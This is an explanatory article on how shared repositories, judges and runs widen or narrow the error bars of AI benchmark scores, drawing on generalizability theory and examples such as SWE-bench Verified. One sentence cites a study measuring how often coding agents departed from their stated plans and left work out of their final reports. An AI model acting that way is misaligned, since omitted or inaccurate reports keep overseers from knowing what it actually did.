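# How shared tasks, repositories and judges affect the uncertainty of AI evaluations

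## Why evaluation scores are not independent observations

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks, grades the results and averages the grades into a score. Companies, researchers and governments use these scores to rank models and to judge whether a new version is better, or more dangerous, than the last. Any score from a finite set of tasks has some error, and the standard way of computing that error treats each graded answer as independent. In most evaluations the graded answers are related, for example because the tasks come from a few code repositories or because one person grades all the outputs. Error bars that ignore these relations can be far too narrow, and for some comparisons they are too wide.

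Statisticians have three main tools for analyzing scores that are not independent. Generalizability theory, which comes from psychology, splits the variation in test scores among its sources. Cluster-robust standard errors allow scores from the same source to be correlated. Crossed mixed models are regressions with a separate error term for each task, each grader and so on.

The simplest score is a pass rate. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, consists of 500 real issues (bug reports and change requests) from GitHub. The agent writes a patch for each issue, which passes or fails on the repository's own tests. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two leading entries on the public leaderboard, as retrieved on 30 July 2026, each resolved 396 issues, a pass rate p of 79.2%. The usual standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.8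 percentage points for n = 500. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.6 points.

That formula assumes that the questions are independent random draws from a much larger, unseen pool, as Miller (2024) sets out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If they are independent, learning that a model passed one question does not change the odds that it passed the next.

Few benchmark papers report any statistical uncertainty. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmark articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, the latest from 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This seems to be the most recent count, since Arawjo (2026) still relied on it in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* in September 2026. The figure includes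 papers with any kind of uncertainty estimate, so the share that also accounted for dependence between scores can't be larger. Among agent benchmarks, *FlyAOC* (2026) lists SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld as influential benchmarks that reported neither confidence intervals nor significance tests.

### Where independence fails

Issues from one codebase share its conventions, architecture and test suite. An agent that handles Django, a Python web framework, well is more likely to solve each Django issue. Reading tests have the same problem when several questions share a passage. DROP, one of Miller's examples, has 9,622 questions about 588 texts, and a model that misreads a text may get several of them wrong.

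A shared grader links outputs in the same way, even when they have nothing else in common. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied a firm whose staff scored recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall index. If the stricter reviewer had worked alone, all the scores would have been lower, and scoring more recordings would not have revealed this.

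Repeated attempts at one task can be independent of each other. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.0007 between attempts at a fixed problem. But when attempts are pooled over a whole benchmark, two attempts at the same problem agree more often than two attempts at different problems, because they share that problem's difficulty.

### A small table of scores

A small invented example can illustrate the terms. Models A and B each write one patch for each of four issues, and two judges each score every patch out of ten.

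| Repository | Issue | A, judge 1 | A, judge 2 | B, judge 1 | B, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| P | 2 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Q | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

An *item* is one task, question or issue that a model is scored on. A *judge* is the person or AI model that grades an output, called a "rater" in psychometrics. A *run* is one attempt by a model at an item. Each model made only one run per issue here. A second run would probably have earned slightly different marks, because language models' outputs vary by chance. Items, judges and runs are *facets*, meaning conditions of measurement that could have been different. A *cluster* is a group of scores with a common source, such as the eight marks from repository P or the eight from judge 2.

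Judges and issues are *crossed* in this design because every judge scores patches for every issue. Issues are *nested* in repositories, since each issue belongs to only one. Issue 1, for example, appears only in P.

Repository P averages 6.5 and Q 3.5. Judge 1 averages 5.5 and judge 2 averages 4.5. Neither gap favours a model, and A and B both average 5. But on every issue, judge 1 scores A one point higher than B, and judge 2 scores B one point higher than A. This is an *interaction*, an effect specific to a combination of factors, here judge and model. An evaluator who hired only judge 1 would see A win on all four issues. Scoring another forty issues with the same judge would make A's lead look more certain, but would not remove the effect of using that judge.

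### What clustering costs

How much uncertainty clustering adds depends on how large the clusters are and how alike the scores within them are. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this likeness as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. At ρ = 0, scores from the same cluster are no more alike than scores from different clusters, and at ρ = 1, all the scores in a cluster are identical. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, equivalently describes ρ as the correlation between two outcomes from the same repository.

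The effect on an average follows from the general formula for the variance of a mean of n scores:

Var(mean) = (1/n²) × [sum of the n variances + sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs of different scores]

With independent scores the covariances are zero. If each score has variance σ², what remains is σ²/n, and for pass/fail scores σ² equals p(1 − p), which gives back the usual standard error. Now put the scores in equal clusters of size m. Each score has m − 1 companions, and its covariance with each of them is ρσ². The variance becomes

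Var(mean) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a mean compared with independent scores. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, where people in the same neighbourhood gave similar answers. Clustering multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent scores that would estimate the mean equally precisely.

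Suppose 500 issues came from 12 repositories of equal size, about 42 issues each, with a hypothetical ρ of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 40.7 × 0.05, or about 3.0, so the true standard error is 1.7 times the naive one, and the 500 issues give about as much information as 165 independent ones. For the leaders' 79.2%, the interval widens from ±3.6 points to ±6.2. A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice in a plot of the data, but it has a large effect here because each issue is correlated with about 41 others.

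The 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified differ greatly in size. According to a breakdown in *SWE-ABS* (2026), Django supplies 231 of the 500 issues and the algebra library SymPy 75, while Seaborn supplies two and Flask one. When clusters are unequal, the m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n, because the number of pairs of related scores in a large cluster grows with the square of its size. Here m is 129, which is the size of the repository an issue comes from, averaged over all 500 issues. The average repository has only 42 issues. At the same hypothetical ρ, the design effect rises to 7.4 and the leaders' interval widens to ±9.7 points.

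| Hypothetical ρ | Design effect, equal repositories | Effective issues | Design effect, actual sizes | Effective issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 355 | 2.3 | 219 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 165 | 7.4 | 67 |
| 0.10 | 5.1 | 99 | 13.8 | 36 |

All of this presumes that the score should speak for other repositories too, and not only for these twelve.

We don't know which row is closest to the truth for pass rates, but researchers have measured correlations for related outcomes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. They found repository-level correlations of 0.155 for how far an agent departed from its stated plan and 0.082 for how much of its work its final report omitted. Russo studied pull requests that agents submitted to public repositories and found correlations of about 0.4 for the time until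 they were merged or closed and 0.26 for rejection. The rejection figure is for an underlying propensity, and correlations on that scale tend to be higher than on raw yes/no outcomes. Maintainers' habits also affect both of Russo's outcomes, whereas benchmark solutions are graded only by a test suite. So ρ for benchmark pass rates may well be lower than any of these numbers. A value of 0.05 would be a reasonable guess.

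Miller measured the effect of shared texts directly by computing standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without an allowance for clustering. On MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, the allowance made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a design effect of 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP but just 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage. The increase is likely to be larger for benchmarks that generate many questions from a few templates. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) has 6,690 questions on industrial maintenance, all derived from 120 rules. If a model that can apply a rule gets nearly all of that rule's questions right, the number of independent observations is closer to 120 than to 6,690.

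The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs, with the item as the cluster. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the notes an AI agent keeps for itself, used 360 runs on 36 facts, ten runs per fact. The correlation within facts was small, 0.077, and the design effect was 1.69. With the runs counted as independent, the difference of interest was 1.99 standard errors from zero, just past the conventional threshold of 1.96. Multiplying the standard error by √1.69 produced an interval that included zero. The paper treats this correction as a rule of thumb and bases its conclusion on a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole facts. On that basis it calls the question decided, "and only just".

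When one judge scores every item, the cluster is the entire data set (m = n), and the effective sample size, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], can never exceed 1/ρ, however large n grows. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributed 16.7% of the total variance in a panel of AI models' essay scores to differences in the judges' overall severity. If ρ is 0.167, the average of one such judge's marks on ten thousand essays would estimate the panel-wide average score no more precisely than six independently judged essays would, and that judge's marks alone would not reveal the problem.

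### Why a difference can be more certain than either score

Most readers of a leaderboard want to know which of two models is better, and here shared structure often helps. For the average scores of models A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Positive covariance among one model's scores increases the variance of their average, but positive covariance between two models' averages reduces the variance of the difference between them. If both models are tested on the same items, an unusually hard batch lowers both averages, and much of that effect cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

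The two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified show how much accounting for shared tasks can reduce the standard error of a difference in scores. Of the 500 issues, Liu and colleagues count 378 that both entries solved and 86 that neither did, which leaves 18 that only the first solved and 18 that only the second solved. The per-issue variance is 0.165 for each entry, the covariance is 378/500 − 0.792², or 0.129, and the correlation is 0.78. Combining the two published standard errors as if the scores were independent gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the difference. Subtracting the covariance reduces it to 1.2. To reach that precision on two separate random samples of issues, each system would have to attempt about 2,300. These figures still treat the issues as independent of one another. The correlation is above the usual range for frontier models, which Anthropic's *A statistical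 approach to model evaluations* (2024) puts at 0.3 to 0.7.

Crossed judges, who all score the same items, help in the same way. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative teamwork with and without AI, four human raters each scored every submission. They differed widely in severity, with average marks from 3.05 to 5.36, but the constant part of each rater's severity cancelled when the study compared teams. If the raters had divided the submissions among themselves, a team's result would have depended partly on who marked it.

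However, only effects that are equal for both models cancel. Interactions, such as those with the two judges in the invented table, remain in the difference and can also be clustered. Some comparisons still show a clear difference after clustering is taken into account. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared a treatment and a control set-up for a single model on SWE-bench Verified. The treatment resolved more issues in six repositories, fewer in none and the same number in five. Its lead was 17.2 points, with an interval of 9.6 to 20.1 after resampling by repository.

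*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) computed the design effect on score differences for nine pairs of neighbouring models, with subjects as clusters. The models were tested on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. The median design effect was 1.88, which is modest for clusters of that size. For two pairs it was 6.7 and 31.5, because the gap between the models came mostly from particular subjects. Estimates of ρ from only 14 clusters are imprecise, so the exact values deserve little weight. If the 31.5 is accurate, an analyst who paired the questions correctly but ignored the subjects would have reported a standard error less than a fifth of the correct size.

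## Whether the error bar refers to these tasks or to tasks like them

Whether to correct for subjects in MMLU-Pro depends on the claim. If an analyst claims that one model beats another at academic exams in general, the 14 subjects are a sample of many, and a different 14 might have reversed the result. If the claim covers only those 14, a repeat of the test would use the same subjects, so differences between subjects add nothing to the error. An error bar describes how much a result would vary if someone repeated the evaluation, so its size is undefined until the analyst specifies which facets the repeat would change.

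A facet is *random* when its levels stand for a wider population that the claim covers, and *fixed* when the claim covers only the levels used. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3), a report for the US standards agency NIST, applies this distinction to items. It defines *benchmark accuracy* as a model's performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* as the model's performance on all potential items similar to those. The same average score can estimate both, but its error as an estimate of benchmark accuracy comes only from variation between runs, while its error as an estimate of generalized accuracy also comes from which items were included.

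### One data set, two standard errors

In this invented example, models A and B each make four runs at the same eight items. The table gives the number of passes.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Model B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 43.75% |

With n items and K runs per item, the two standard errors (SE) are

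SE²(benchmark) = (1/n²) × [sum over items of sᵢ²/K]

SE²(generalized) = (1/n) × [variance of the n item pass rates]

where sᵢ² is the variance among the runs on item i. Model A's results vary between runs only on items 4, 5 and 6, where sᵢ² is 0.25, 0.25 and 0.33. The standard error for benchmark accuracy is therefore √(0.208/64), or 5.7 percentage points. A's eight pass rates range from 0 to 1 and have a variance of 0.179, so the standard error for generalized accuracy is √(0.179/8), or 14.9 points.

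The second formula has no separate term for runs because chance variation between runs already spreads out the item pass rates. Miller splits the total into its two parts:

Var(mean) = [Var(x) + E(σᵢ²)/K] / n

Here x is the model's true pass rate on an item, Var(x) is the variance of that rate across the population of items, and E(σᵢ²) is the average variance between runs. The error in benchmark accuracy comes only from the second term, which shrinks towards zero as runs are added. With 100 runs per item and the same underlying variances, A's standard error would fall to 1.1 points for benchmark accuracy but only to 13.9 for generalized accuracy.

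Treating A's 32 results as independent would give a standard error of 8.6 points, which is too large for these eight items and too small for items like them. With one run per item, the usual formula √(p(1 − p)/n) estimates the error in generalized accuracy. So the ±3.6 points for the leaders on SWE-bench Verified already applied to issues like those 500, if issues are independent. The interval for the 500 issues themselves should be narrower, but we can't estimate by how much from one run per issue.

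The choice can also change the conclusion of a comparison. A leads B by 18.75 points. For these eight items alone, only chance variation between runs could alter the lead, so its standard error is 8.1 points and it is 2.3 standard errors from zero. To generalize to similar items, the analyst computes the standard error of the average of the eight item-by-item differences. This is 15.5 points, which puts the lead only 1.2 standard errors from zero. The standard error is larger because the lead comes almost entirely from items 3 and 4, which A usually passes and B never does, and another eight items might include none like them. The same thing happens with real models. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the agency's findings on 22 frontier models, notes that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

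### The argument in psychology

Psychologists have argued about this problem for more than half a century. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates it with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. An analysis that treats the words as fixed supports only the first title, though most researchers would choose the second.

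Herbert Clark named the mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Psychologists at the time routinely allowed for the possibility that other participants would have responded differently, but not for the possibility that other words would have produced different responses. Clark's remedy combined two test statistics. F₁ compares an effect with its variation among participants, and F₂ compares it with its variation among words. The combined statistic, min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂), is smaller than either, so it is large only when the effect is large relative to both kinds of variation.

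Simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) showed that using F₁ or F₂ alone could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. The remedy, min F′, was too cautious when the words differed little from one another or when the effect varied little between participants.

Other psychologists objected that researchers seldom choose words at random. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999) pointed out in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that experimenters often match the words in different conditions, or rotate them so that each word appears in every condition. Differences between words then largely cancel, so a test against variation among participants can be enough.

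This is a good objection to using min F′ mechanically, and part of it applies to AI evaluations, where two models usually attempt the same items. But an advantage that exists on only some items does not cancel, as items 3 and 4 in the table show. *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers, 2003) discusses rotated designs where only some items show the effect. Matching also narrows the claim. An experiment that uses only short, common words, however carefully matched, gives little support to a conclusion about long, rare ones.

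The problem was still widespread in brain imaging decades later. Of 100 experiments that Westfall and colleagues reviewed, 63 used several stimuli and clearly aimed to generalize beyond them. The team reanalysed existing data with stimuli treated as random and found that the standard method had inflated test statistics by 50–200% in most data sets. In their simulations, the inflation grew with the number of participants and shrank with the number of stimuli. Adding participants gives a more precise estimate of the response to the same few pictures, as adding runs does for a model's performance on the same eight items.

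Tal Yarkoni, a co-author of that study, extended the criticism to psychology as a whole in *The generalizability crisis* (2020). Researchers almost always treat participants as random, but rarely do the same for the stimuli, tasks or research sites that they also want to generalize over. Yarkoni considers a facet fixed if changing it would change the research question. Switching to a different kind of task may change the question, but recruiting a new group of participants does not. On this view, whether a statistical model is correct depends on whether it matches the range of situations that the researcher's words cover.

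### Whether benchmark items should count as fixed

The items in most benchmarks are not a random sample. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls a benchmark "a curated selection of questions and answers". This is one argument for treating items as fixed, because a standard error for random sampling then seems out of place. But the lack of random sampling also weakens the support for claims about other items, and switching to the narrower error bar for fixed items would make those claims look more certain.

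Curation can make the generalized standard error too large, because a designer who spreads items over all the topics in a field may represent the field better than a random draw would. The analyst can allow for this by treating the topics as fixed and the items within each topic as random. The standard error then excludes differences between topics but still includes differences between items within a topic.

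A second argument is that the leaderboard score is itself what we want to measure, which is true for some purposes. A competition may award its prize to whoever solves the most problems in a given set, and a company may want to check whether an update has broken any of the tasks in its own test suite. Westfall and colleagues make the same exception for stimuli that exhaust the population of interest. In such cases, a standard error for new items would hide real differences in benchmark accuracy.

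Most published scores are used to support claims about more than the tasks in the benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity* observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so a model that does well on a set of mathematics problems is taken to be good at mathematics. People choose a coding agent to fix new issues, not the 500 in a benchmark that maintainers have already fixed. For such claims, treating items as random is the better default.

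If the items are treated as a random sample, it is hard to say what population they come from. Miller's *super-population*, the unseen pool of questions behind the usual formula, could contain anything. A more definite population is the set of items that the same writers, sources and filters would produce if the designers started again. For SWE-bench Verified, that means more issues with usable tests from popular open-source Python projects. This is narrower than software engineering in general, so a reader who cares about private code in another language can't assume that the interval covers it.

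### Repositories, judges and models

The same choice arises for every other facet.

| Facet | Claim if fixed | Claim if random |
|---|---|---|
| Items | A solves more of these 500 issues | A solves more issues like these |
| Repositories | A solves more issues from these 12 projects | A solves more issues from projects like these |
| Judges | These judges rate A higher | Judges like these would rate A higher |
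| Models | This scaffold helps this model | This scaffold helps models like this one |

An evaluator can treat the repositories as fixed and the issues as random. This suits a company that will keep using an agent on the same repositories, since the agent will face new issues but not new repositories. The reverse is impossible, because new repositories have new issues.

At the hypothetical intraclass correlation of 0.05 used earlier, the leaders' 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified has an interval of ±9.7 points if the 12 repositories are treated as a sample from a larger population. If the repositories are treated as fixed, in their present proportions, variation between them adds no uncertainty, and the interval for the same data is about ±3.5 points.

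The wider interval is also less trustworthy, because 12 repositories give only a rough idea of how much repositories differ. *Statistical models*, an online textbook chapter for linguists, simulates samples of five groups. In one sample the groups happened to be very similar, so the random-facet interval was narrow and missed the true value badly. SWE-bench Verified has more groups, but two of them supply 61% of the issues.

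A judge in an AI evaluation is like the experimenter in a psychology study. *The Experimenter-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (Harper, Schuldt and Bonge, 1992) argued that few studies had a valid basis for generalizing beyond the experimenters who conducted them. An evaluation with one judge has the same limitation. If a benchmark's rules name a particular AI model as judge, the score can legitimately mean "good by this judge's standards", but a claim that the outputs are good by other judges' standards needs data from other judges.

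Models are usually treated as fixed, because a buyer or regulator wants to know about particular ones. They are treated as random when the claim is about a method. *Same Model, Different Harness* measured how much a single model gained from a change to its *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools and turns its outputs into actions, so its interval does not cover the chance that another model would gain less. To generalize over models, researchers would have to test the scaffold on several and include the variation between them in the error.

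Runs are treated as random in nearly every claim, since hardly anyone cares about one particular batch of outputs. The other facets can be treated as fixed or random, and both choices can be valid in the same report. An evaluator could publish one interval for these items and another for items like them, and label each.

### Errors that no standard error covers

Treating a facet as random does not make its levels representative. *Statistical models* distinguishes the sampled population, which the data represent, from the target population, which the researcher wants to describe. A standard error covers chance differences between the sample and the sampled population, but not differences between the two populations. These may differ for most benchmarks, which are convenience samples made from whatever was easy to collect and grade.

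Models may also have seen the items in public benchmarks during training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes from three experiments that benchmark scores reflect a mixture of memorization and generalization. A model that has memorized answers does get those items right, so its benchmark accuracy is correct for those items but a poor guide to its performance on new ones. The paper also lists drawing conclusions about broad occupational competence from narrow benchmarks as a common pitfall.

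Suppose a model can solve 70% of problems of some kind, but its training data included the answers to a tenth of a benchmark's items, so it gets all of those right. Its expected score is 0.9 × 70% + 10%, or 73%. With 500 independent items, the 95% interval is about ±3.9 points and will include the true 70% more often than not. With 5,000 items and the same share of leaked answers, the expected score is still 73% but the interval shrinks to about ±1.2 points, so it will almost always exclude the true 70%.

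Secret test items address the leak. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data sets developers cannot see (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, 2026). Researchers and other experts can volunteer the data sets, so the agency still has to judge whether the contributed tasks resemble the work it wants to know about.

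## Splitting score variance with generalizability theory

Which facets count as random depends on the claim, but the amount of error they add has to be estimated from data. Judges who all apply a rubric in the same way add almost no error, whereas judges with different tastes can add more than the choice of items does. Generalizability theory uses one set of scores to estimate how much each facet contributes to the variance in scores, and then predicts how precise an evaluation with other numbers of items and judges would be.

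Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam set out generalizability theory in full in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Until then, psychologists had mostly relied on classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus a random error, X = T + E. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T.

E combines all the sources of error, but each of the usual ways of measuring reliability captures only some of them. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a course from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), compares several. Giving people the same items on two occasions treats differences between occasions as error, but not differences between items. Cronbach's coefficient alpha, which needs only one occasion, does the reverse. Giving people different items on different occasions counts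 both as error and almost always yields the lowest reliability. One test can therefore have three reliabilities, and its designer cannot learn from any one of them whether to add items or occasions.

Generalizability theory replaces E with a separate variance for each source of error, and the true score with a *universe score*. The *object of measurement* is whatever the evaluation scores or ranks, usually a person for Cronbach's team and an AI model here. Its universe score is the average it would earn over every condition the decision maker would accept as equally good. Those conditions make up the *universe of generalization*, which is wider when more facets count as random. The psychometrician Robert Brennan argues in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (2003) that this conceptual framework is the most important part of the theory, more so than its statistics, which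 come largely from the analysis of variance.

### Seven sources of variance

Suppose every model attempts every item and every judge scores every output. The score that model m earns on item i from judge j is

X(mij) = μ + ν(m) + ν(i) + ν(j) + ν(mi) + ν(mj) + ν(ij) + ν(mij)

Here μ is the overall average, and each ν is a deviation that averages zero. Model m's general advantage is ν(m), for example, and ν(mj) is any extra credit that judge j gives to model m in particular. The theory defines these deviations so that they are uncorrelated, and their variances therefore add up to the variance of a single score:

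σ²(X) = σ²(m) + σ²(i) + σ²(j) + σ²(mi) + σ²(mj) + σ²(ij) + σ²(mij)

The seven terms on the right are the *variance components*.

| Component | What a large value means |
|---|---|
| Model, σ²(m) | Models differ in their average over all items and judges. |
| Item, σ²(i) | Some items are harder than others for every model. |
| Judge, σ²(j) | Some judges are stricter than others with every model. |
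| Model × item, σ²(mi) | Models do well on different items. One may fix database issues that another fails, and do worse elsewhere. |
| Model × judge, σ²(mj) | Judges favour different models, perhaps because one judge likes the long answers that a particular model tends to write. |
| Item × judge, σ²(ij) | A judge is unusually strict on certain items, whichever model attempts them. |
| Residual, σ²(mij) | A judge's opinion of one output differs from what all the other effects predict, or the judge is inconsistent. |

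Only σ²(m) is signal. The other six can all contribute to error, depending on what the evaluator wants to conclude.

Chance variation between runs has no row of its own. If each model makes one run per item and all the judges score that output, a lucky run raises every judge's score, so this variation is counted in σ²(mi). Several runs per item would separate it from a real interaction between model and item. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, shows this by simulation for right-or-wrong answers. Having each judge grade the same output several times would separate the judge's inconsistency from the rest of the residual. When a test suite does the grading, the only terms are σ²(m), σ²(i) and σ²(mi), and σ²(mi) still includes the variation between runs.

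Repeated scores show how consistent a judge is only if the judge scores the answer afresh each time. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of benchmarks that use AI judges, Anand (2026) had nine judges score each answer three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical, character for character, because the service relaying the requests had stored the earlier response and returned it again. An analyst who missed this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

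### Estimating the components

A study that collects scores to estimate the components is a *G study* (G for generalizability). The classical method works from *mean squares*. To get the mean square for models, the analyst takes each model's average score, computes the variance of those averages, and multiplies it by the number of scores in each average. The result reflects more than real differences between models, because each average also includes that model's luck with the particular items and judges. With n(i) items and n(j) judges, its expected value is

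E[MS(m)] = σ²(mij) + n(i)σ²(mj) + n(j)σ²(mi) + n(i)n(j)σ²(m)

The mean square for model × item has the expected value σ²(mij) + n(j)σ²(mi), and the one for model × judge has σ²(mij) + n(i)σ²(mj). Subtracting both from MS(m) removes the contributions of σ²(mi) and σ²(mj), but it subtracts the residual variance σ²(mij) twice, so the analyst adds one residual mean square back. Dividing the result by n(i)n(j) gives an estimate of σ²(m).

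An exercise in *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) shows the whole calculation. One hundred people, who take the place of the models, answer five essay questions, and six judges mark every answer.

| Effect | Mean square | Calculation | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.20 | (6.20 − 1.60 − 0.26 + 0.16) / (5 × 6) | 0.15 |
| Item | 57.60 | (57.60 − 1.60 − 8.16 + 0.16) / (100 × 6) | 0.08 |
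| Judge | 28.26 | (28.26 − 0.26 − 8.16 + 0.16) / (100 × 5) | 0.04 |
| Person × item | 1.60 | (1.60 − 0.16) / 6 | 0.24 |
| Person × judge | 0.26 | (0.26 − 0.16) / 5 | 0.02 |
| Item × judge | 8.16 | (8.16 − 0.16) / 100 | 0.08 |
| Residual | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Items have by far the largest mean square but only a modest variance component, because each item's average is based on 600 scores and the mean square scales with that number. The largest component is person × item, which means that people differ more in which questions suit them than in how well they write overall.

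The method can produce negative variance estimates because it subtracts mean squares. In the invented scores for models A and B, with four issues and two judges, both models average 5, so MS(m) is zero. Judge 1 favours A and judge 2 favours B, so MS(mj) is 4, while MS(mi) and the residual mean square are both zero. The estimate of σ²(m) is therefore (0 − 0 − 4 + 0)/(4 × 2), or −0.5.

A variance cannot be negative, so the true value is not −0.5. The estimate is negative because the two models' averages are closer together than would be expected by chance, given how much the judges disagree. This usually happens when the true component is small and the sample is too small to measure it. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, a review of work on the theory from 1973 to 1980, add that a wrongly specified model can also produce a negative estimate. Cronbach's team proposed replacing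 a negative estimate with zero and using that zero in the other calculations. This is reasonable, but it biases the results, and the zero does not prove that the facet has no effect. Likelihood and Bayesian methods can avoid negative estimates.

### Error in a ranking and error against a threshold

The components describe single scores, whereas evaluators nearly always use averages. A *D study* (D for decision) uses the components to predict the error in an average over any chosen numbers of items and judges. These numbers need not match the G study. With capital letters for averages over the items and judges used, model m's average score is

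X̄(m) = μ + ν(m) + [ν(I) + ν(J) + ν(IJ)] + [ν(mI) + ν(mJ) + ν(mIJ)]

The universe score is μ + ν(m), so the terms in both brackets are error. The left-hand bracket contains effects that are the same for every model, such as easy items or lenient judges, and the right-hand bracket contains effects that differ from model to model.

A company might require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a test of dangerous skills. Lenient judges could push a model over that line, so both brackets matter. Their sum is the *absolute error*, Δ. If the company only wants to rank its models, lenient judges raise all the scores equally and the order stays the same. The error is then just the right-hand bracket, which is the *relative error*, δ. Averaging divides each component by the number of levels averaged over:

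σ²(δ) = σ²(mi)/n(i) + σ²(mj)/n(j) + σ²(mij)/[n(i)n(j)]

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(i)/n(i) + σ²(j)/n(j) + σ²(ij)/[n(i)n(j)]

Each kind of error has its own coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1. The *generalizability coefficient*, Eρ², is the share of variance that is signal when only relative error counts. The *index of dependability*, Φ, is the same share when absolute error counts:

Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(δ)]

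Φ = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(Δ)]

Since absolute error includes everything in relative error, Φ cannot exceed Eρ². When items are the only facet, Eρ² equals Cronbach's alpha.

For a comparison of two models, a standard error is more useful than either coefficient. If both models attempt the same items and face the same judges, the left-hand bracket cancels, which leaves one relative error for each model. If these are independent, their variances add:

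SE(A − B) = √[2σ²(δ)]

This standard error is an average over all pairs of models in the population. Two versions of one model probably fail on many of the same items. If so, their relative errors are correlated and the true standard error is smaller. For a particular pair, the item-by-item differences give a more direct estimate, but with only one judge that estimate leaves out the part that comes from σ²(mj).

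Anand multiplies this standard error by 1.96 to get the smallest difference that would count as significant. With 30 items, one judge and one grading, that difference was 0.63 points on a five-point scale for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots. Using all 80 of the benchmark's items lowered it only to 0.54. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench that Anand found in published papers were smaller than that, with a median of 0.17. But the calculation treats the judge as random. If a paper claims only that its method scores higher with one named judge, σ²(mj) is no longer error, and some of those improvements might be distinguishable from chance.

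### A worked D study

The best-known example of a D study uses a voluntary science test that California gave to pupils in 1989–90. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, treated such tests as samples from a universe of tasks, occasions, judges and methods. Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, works through the California data. Pupils spent about 15 minutes at each of five stations. At one they worked out which materials conduct electricity, and at another they tested lake water to find out why fish were dying. Three judges scored all the written answers from 0 to 4.

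The table's first column of numbers gives the variance components for a single score, and the other two give each component's contribution to a pupil's average under two designs.

| Component | Single score | 5 tasks, 3 judges | 10 tasks, 1 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.298 |
| Task | 0.092 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Judge | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Pupil × task | 0.493 | 0.099 | 0.049 |
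| Pupil × judge | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Task × judge | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Residual | 0.148 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Relative error variance | | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Absolute error variance | | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Eρ² | | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Φ | | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Ratings per pupil | | 15 | 10 |

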